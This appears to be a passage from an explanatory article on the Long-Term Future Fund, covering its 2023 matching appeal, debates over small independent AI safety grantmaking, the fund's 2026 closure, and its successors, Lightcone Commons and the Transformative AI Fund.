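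Zabel's statement is partly compatible with this. She wrote that donors should not necessarily interpret the match as a strong endorsement, and that Open Philanthropy wanted to save its support for the projects it thought best. But she also said that the funds had reasonable processes and had often supported valuable projects that Open Philanthropy had not come across. Open Philanthropy had also left open the possibility of further matching, perhaps at a lower rate. The decision may have reflected both a wish for independent funders and a lower opinion of the LTFF's marginal grants.

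In the September session, an anonymous reader asked why Open Philanthropy did not fund the LTFF's best applications if they were as good as Habryka claimed. Bergal, speaking for herself, estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy. She guessed that the best opportunities were mainly in AI safety research, for which Open Philanthropy had no open application process. It had one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants, and many of its grantmakers were extremely short of time. Bergal therefore warned against taking a lack of Open Philanthropy funding as evidence that a project was poor.

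Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy was not set up to handle so many small applications, and also disagreed with many of its funding decisions. Parikh added that sharing a chair had helped less than people might expect. Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to evaluating applications that the LTFF liked but could not afford, so Parikh was working out a way to share them without obliging it to evaluate them.

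These answers explain why Open Philanthropy might miss good individual projects, but not why it didn't give the LTFF more money, which would have taken very little staff time. One possible reason is independence, since a larger grant would have made the LTFF more reliant on Open Philanthropy. Another is St. Jules's suggestion. It is unclear from the public statements how much each reason mattered.

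### What the appeal raised

By 13 September, the LTFF had received or been firmly promised about $1.1 million, which matching increased to $3.3 million. Parikh had forecast $720,000 in donations over the whole six months. Zhang thought some regular donors had probably given early because of the appeal, so part of the increase may have been money that would otherwise have arrived in later months.

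The money allowed the fund to spend about $550,000 a month. Zhang estimated that this would cover everything at the $1 million level of the fund's list of example grants and about half of what the $5 million level would add. Zhang no longer considered the LTFF very short of money for the next six months, though it was still about $450,000 a month below its target.

Some potential donors held back for reasons unrelated to the size of the gap. One commenter on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, said they would have sent $300,000–400,000 that day if they were not worried that AI safety funding actually advanced AI capabilities. Even the lower amount would have brought in $900,000 with matching, more than a fifth of the $4.1 million shortfall.

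Zhang announced on 21 December that donors had used up the LTFF's full match. Their $1.75 million in donations brought the total, including the match, to $5.25 million, about $0.95 million less than the fund had wanted for the six months. The LTFF still paid out only about half of its $1 million monthly target between May 2023 and March 2024, according to Zhang and colleagues.

The same offer raised less for the EA Infrastructure Fund. *EA Infrastructure Fund's Plan to Focus on Principles-First EA* (Linch, calebp and Barnes 2023) reported in an update on 2 January 2024 that donors had used about $1.5 million of the fund's $3.5 million match. That implies donations of roughly $750,000, less than half of what the LTFF had raised. A gift to the Infrastructure Fund was therefore still likely to bring in matching money that Open Philanthropy would not otherwise have paid, while a gift to the LTFF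 no longer could.

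## Whether small funders should back small alignment projects, and why the fund closed

Donors who answered the 2023 appeal were also funding the LTFF's way of making grants. The fund made many small grants, relied mostly on part-time evaluators and was trying to become independent of Open Philanthropy. Linch and calebp defended all three in their appeal, then listed reasons to give elsewhere.

### The case for a small independent funder

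Linch and calebp knew of no larger funder in the field that took applications from anyone at any time, and thought an open form reached people whom funders would miss if they relied on personal contacts. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal guessed that rolling applications had considerably increased the fund's impact for this reason. She estimated that only about a tenth of the fund's better applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy, which supports this view. But an open form only helps unknown applicants if evaluators judge them fairly, and Kagan thought that fund managers short of time had favoured people they already knew.

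A small first grant also lets someone try the work before anyone commits much money. Six months of successful research gives the person results to show an employer or a larger funder, and if the research goes badly, the fund has typically lost tens of thousands of dollars rather than millions.

Another part of the appeal was Parikh's hope that a second funder would make it safer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. This could only work for small projects, since the LTFF could not have replaced Open Philanthropy's support for an organisation that spent millions a year. By late 2024 one fund manager was making a similar argument about AI companies, which employ many of the field's technical researchers. The fund manager argued that people who hope to work for these companies may hesitate to criticise them, but admitted that the LTFF was nowhere near a sufficient counterweight.

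Linch and calebp also saw an advantage in part-time evaluators. Grantmakers in this field seldom learn much from results, so they should benefit from spending most of the week on research or running an organisation, where they get regular evidence about what works. This is plausible, but neither author compared the grants of part-time and full-time evaluators, and the arrangement contributed to the slow replies that applicants complained about.

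### Three objections

Linch and calebp raised three objections themselves and called them structural, meaning that they did not expect to resolve them.

One concern was that pooling donations puts more decisions in the hands of a few people. The LTFF centralised decisions if hundreds of donors would otherwise have chosen for themselves, but it spread them out if those donors would have given everything to Open Philanthropy. When EA Funds launched the LTFF's successor in 2026, it argued that individual donors mostly hear about visible organisations, which tend to have the least need for extra money. It conceded that a few well-connected donors might do better on their own.

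Another was that small grants support a community of people who live from one grant to the next, when some of them might do more good in technology, policy or academia. In its launch post, EA Funds raised the opposite concern, that people who cannot get money in time may settle for a PhD or a secure job that could be less useful. The two sides disagree about the value of those other jobs, which probably differs from person to person. The field could lose a lot if a stipend keeps a capable engineer from joining a good team, with a manager and colleagues, but it loses little if the recipient is someone no employer would hire.

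The hardest objection to answer was that funders might back harmful projects. A fund has less control over its grantees than a director has over staff, and a grantee might publish dangerous information or damage the field's reputation. Having more funders can make this worse, because when several people can each act alone, the most optimistic of them decides whether something happens. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of backing a particular harmful project. If two funders judge it independently, the chance that at least one funds it is 19%.

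Linch and calebp replied that the LTFF helped identify harmful projects while keeping this problem in mind. They were also wary of information cascades, in which funders copy each other's verdicts and spread the first one's mistake. Sharing verdicts reduces the first danger but increases the second. Funders could share facts about an applicant without sharing their conclusions, but the LTFF's part-time managers did not have time for that.

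### The video game grant

A forum critic objected to a $100,000 LTFF grant for a video game. The critic thought donors expected the fund to be about as rigorous as GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, even for speculative work.

A fund manager who had not led the evaluation replied that the LTFF had never been that rigorous, and apologised if it had given that impression. Its average grant was about $40,000, while GiveWell's was over $5 million, and the manager guessed that effort per grant differed by even more than this hundredfold. There are also no randomised trials of ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, and people often disagree about whether a project would help or do harm. The LTFF saw its grants as seed money, with larger funders able to take over successful projects. The manager suggested that donors who wanted more rigour look at established organisations such as the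 Nuclear Threat Initiative.

This is a fair defence of spending only a few hours on a typical grant, but the game cost two and a half times the average, and the reply was about the fund's general standards rather than the game's merits. Another commenter found the seed-money argument reasonable but hard to reconcile with Parikh's earlier remark that existing funders could already fund so much that many of the projects they turned down looked harmful or had little upside. A funder that decides quickly on uncertain projects should expect to turn down some good ones too.

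### What grantees did next

In a comment collected in *All of calebp's Comments + Replies*, Parikh said he had spent about 20 minutes looking up about 18 early-career grantees and found at least 14 doing work clearly relevant to AI safety, effective altruism or catastrophic risks. He could not quickly trace the other four.

Parikh was responding to a worry about "bycatch", people whom a movement attracts but has no good use for. The result made him moderately less worried about this among LTFF grantees, though he did not think it should change other people's minds much. Someone objected that grantees are the most persistent and accomplished applicants, and so the least likely to become bycatch. Parikh had expected grantees to be especially vulnerable because the fund had encouraged them to enter the field.

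Both could be right, but the objection limits what the check can show. At least 78% of the group stayed in relevant work, which is encouraging for anyone worried that grantees soon leave the field. It is weak evidence that the grants made the difference, since determined applicants might have found another way in. A better test would follow applicants just above and just below the funding bar. The check also does not measure the quality of anyone's work, or what they would have done in another career.

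Outside evaluation does not fill this gap. Giving What We Can's 2023 findings on the LTFF cover its applicants, selection process and room for more funding. The evaluators knew of no clearly better option for reducing catastrophic risks, but they found no justifiable reason to prefer the LTFF to a similar fund run by Longview, so they split their own fund's money equally between the two. They spent an average of only ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence. Linch and calebp said they were working with outside investigators to evaluate past grants. Their own best guess was that the LTFF's grants had looked about as promising in advance as Open Philanthropy's, but they called this a "pretty loose statement".

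### Should founders start companies instead?

Parikh had doubts about small non-profit projects too. In November 2023 he wondered whether larger, established organisations deserved the LTFF's money, though the fund kept making small grants. In April 2025 he questioned whether many founders should be asking for donations.

Parikh argued in *Consider starting a for-profit company instead* (calebp, 2025) that ambitious people who want to do good often mistakenly start non-profits. Companies can grow larger, and he thought non-profits found it extremely difficult to operate on more than about $30 million a year. Companies also learn faster whether anyone wants what they make, because unhappy customers stop paying, whereas few people complain about a bad free service. Founders gain experience and may become rich enough to fund others.

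His most distinctive argument was that a dollar from an investor takes much less away from other good projects than a dollar from a donor. Donors who share a founder's values would probably have spent their money well anyway, but most investors would not have spent theirs on anything altruistic.

The most detailed reply came from a commenter called huw, who had turned down a programme for people who plan to found companies and donate the proceeds. Instead, huw became chief technology officer of Kaya Guides, a mental health charity. Using past results, huw estimated that founding a company would yield a median of $2 million and a mean of $56 million in donations, while a charity from the same incubator would raise a median of about $500,000 and a mean of $6 million. The model was rough, and its figure of $11 billion for the top 5% of companies cannot be right if the mean is $56 million.

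Parikh objected that these amounts were not comparable, because money that a founder gives away is a benefit, while money that a charity raises from like-minded donors is a cost until its work justifies it. He was right, and this strengthens the financial case for companies. But huw's decision depended more on other things, including motivation and the fear that investors would push a growing company to make more money at the expense of its mission. Parikh thought people exaggerated this danger, since companies rarely change direction much once they are large. huw's example, the online therapy company BetterHelp, suggests that a company can sacrifice its mission without changing direction much. According to huw, it nearly doubled its prices in five years while offering much the same service, which presumably made it unaffordable for some people who needed it.

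Other commenters thought that companies fail far more often, or that most people in effective altruism are poorly suited to running one. Parikh doubted that companies fail far more often after adjusting for ambition, but mostly agreed with the second point. He said he had meant to list neglected advantages rather than give a balanced view, and that he still spent most of his time trying to fund non-profits.

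For alignment, a lot depends on whether anyone will pay. One commenter expected AI companies to adopt safety tools they had bought and to ignore free ones. Carol made a similar case in a later Manifund article, advising founders to ask who benefits from their work and whether any of those people can pay. Carol pointed to Apollo Research and Elicit, which began as non-profits and created for-profit companies to grow. This advice suits testing services and software, but it does not suit much of what the LTFF funded, such as basic research that anyone can use for free or a newcomer's first six months in the field.

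A grantmaker at Longview replied to Carol that if donations were about to grow enormously, it might soon be easier than ever to start an ambitious non-profit. Carol was not sure that a lack of money was holding funders back. They might be more afraid of funding harmful projects or filling the field with weak ones, in which case more money would not make them faster or bolder.

### Why the LTFF closed

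Parikh faced a version of this question when he announced the closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). The EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) page dates his post to 11 August 2026, the day EA Funds launched the successor. He said his reasons for closing the fund were his own and that other fund managers might disagree with some of them.

He first pointed out that few funders had supported AI safety in 2017, but several now made large numbers of grants for technical research, policy and career changes. As recently as late 2024, a fund manager had doubted that anyone would soon replace everything the LTFF did, because earlier replacements had mostly failed or covered only part of its work. One of the newer programmes is the Alignment Project, for which the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its partners have raised £27 million.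 It chose 60 grantees in its first round from more than 800 applications. Those applications came from 466 institutions, so the programme is probably not much use to someone without an employer.

Employees of AI companies were expected to give away billions of dollars. Parikh did not think a shortage of evaluators' hours was the main obstacle to spending this money, although many people thought the field would need more grantmakers. He cared more about noticing important ideas that others had overlooked and acting on them quickly. He thought full-time grantmakers were poorly placed to do this because they spent too little time on technical work or building organisations to form deep opinions of their own. This was the 2023 argument for part-time evaluators, applied to much larger sums. He accepted that dedicated staff were useful for processing many small applications.

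The fund managers also had other work that seemed more valuable. Habryka, for example, had just started a funding platform called Lightcone Commons.

The last reason for the closure was friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Parikh had co-written *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, which called EA Funds a natural fit for the organisation. A year after the planned merger date, he wrote that many of the grants he was most excited about, including grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics, created legal or reputational risks for CEA. The LTFF had spent 2023 trying to rely less on its largest funder, but over time these risks to CEA had led Parikh to limit the grants he would consider. He thought CEA's choice was reasonable but did not want to work under it.

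These reasons better explain why the team wanted to leave than why the field no longer needed such a fund. Parikh wanted to preserve a well-known place where unknown people could apply at any time, and he gave the successor money to provide one. He closed the LTFF instead of handing over its name because he thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people.

About $3.7 million remained. The LTFF's managers kept control of three-quarters, or about $2.8 million, for existing applicants and other longtermist projects. The rest, about $0.9 million, went to the new fund.

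### Lightcone Commons

Most of the managers' share was to go through Lightcone Commons. Habryka's launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), lists about $2 million from the LTFF for the first round, out of roughly $24 million in tentative commitments.

Each funder on the platform ranks projects, or evaluators whose judgement they trust, and sets how much each should get before money goes to the next. Evaluators rank projects in the same way. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If one is giving away $10 million and the other $2 million, and both want a project to have $120,000, the first pays $100,000 and the second $20,000. Funders waiting for each other to pay first is a common problem in philanthropy, and under this system neither gains by doing so.

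Like the LTFF, the system relies on people with other jobs. According to *Lightcone Commons*, a new evaluator should expect to spend at least 40–50 hours getting started and another 20–30 in each quarterly round. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, so someone who directs $2 million earns $40,000. Their pay therefore depends on how many funders trust them, which may not reflect how well their grants turn out.

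Two of the objections to the LTFF also apply here. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures, accounted for about $15 million of the tentative total, so much of the money still came from two people. No participant can block another's grant, which protects unpopular ideas but also means that one optimistic funder can let a harmful project go ahead.

Parikh and Habryka were both evaluators in the first round, and Habryka runs the platform. To avoid an apparent conflict of interest, Lightcone waived its usual fees on the LTFF's contribution, which would have been about $100,000 on $2 million. A commenter welcomed this but said the more important conflict was over who got the grants, because in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter thought this was unavoidable and acceptable as long as everyone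 recognised it. It is also a drawback of using evaluators who work in the field, since their useful experience comes with personal ties.

Lightcone Commons has since decided its first grants and published a report on the round, as it announced in *The commons without the tragedy*. It is much too early to know whether the projects it chose will succeed.

### The Transformative AI Fund's bet

EA Funds drew almost the opposite lesson about staffing. The Transformative AI Fund (TAIF) has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who previously ran an AI grantmaking programme and co-founded a non-profit. It was also hiring a full-time programme officer, who would spend more than 80% of their time on grants. EA Funds modelled this on its Animal Welfare Fund, whose recent growth it credited mainly to a full-time leader and the team she hired. That growth is better evidence that full-time staff can raise money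 and run a fund well than that they choose better grants. Lundin also contrasts less sharply with Parikh because he has built organisations himself.

The two funds also differ in what they hope small grants will produce. The LTFF often paid individuals to do research or change careers. EA Funds thinks the field now has many training programmes and too few organisations to employ the people they train. It expects more people to try to start organisations if they can get early money quickly, and says a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot happens. TAIF plans to keep most grants below $150,000 and expects most to achieve little, with a few large successes making up for the rest.

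This plan assumes that much more money is coming. EA Funds cited an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to philanthropy, and argued that organisations must exist before they can use the money. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the expected money depended on two AI companies listing on the stock market. Anthropic has since listed. In October, before that listing, Chen (2026) asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely the leading AI companies were to lose most of their value within two years. One person he consulted passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were also heavily invested in AI, so a crash could hurt existing funders as well as new ones. Organisations that TAIF had helped to start would then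 be looking for their next grant when money was scarce.

EA Funds asked people to judge TAIF by its quarterly reports and promised the first before the end of 2026, but it does not appear to have published one by early December. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says that its 2023 evaluation of the LTFF does not carry over to a fund with a new team and scope. Giving What We Can plans to evaluate TAIF in early 2027 and, until then, lists it as an option for donors without recommending it.
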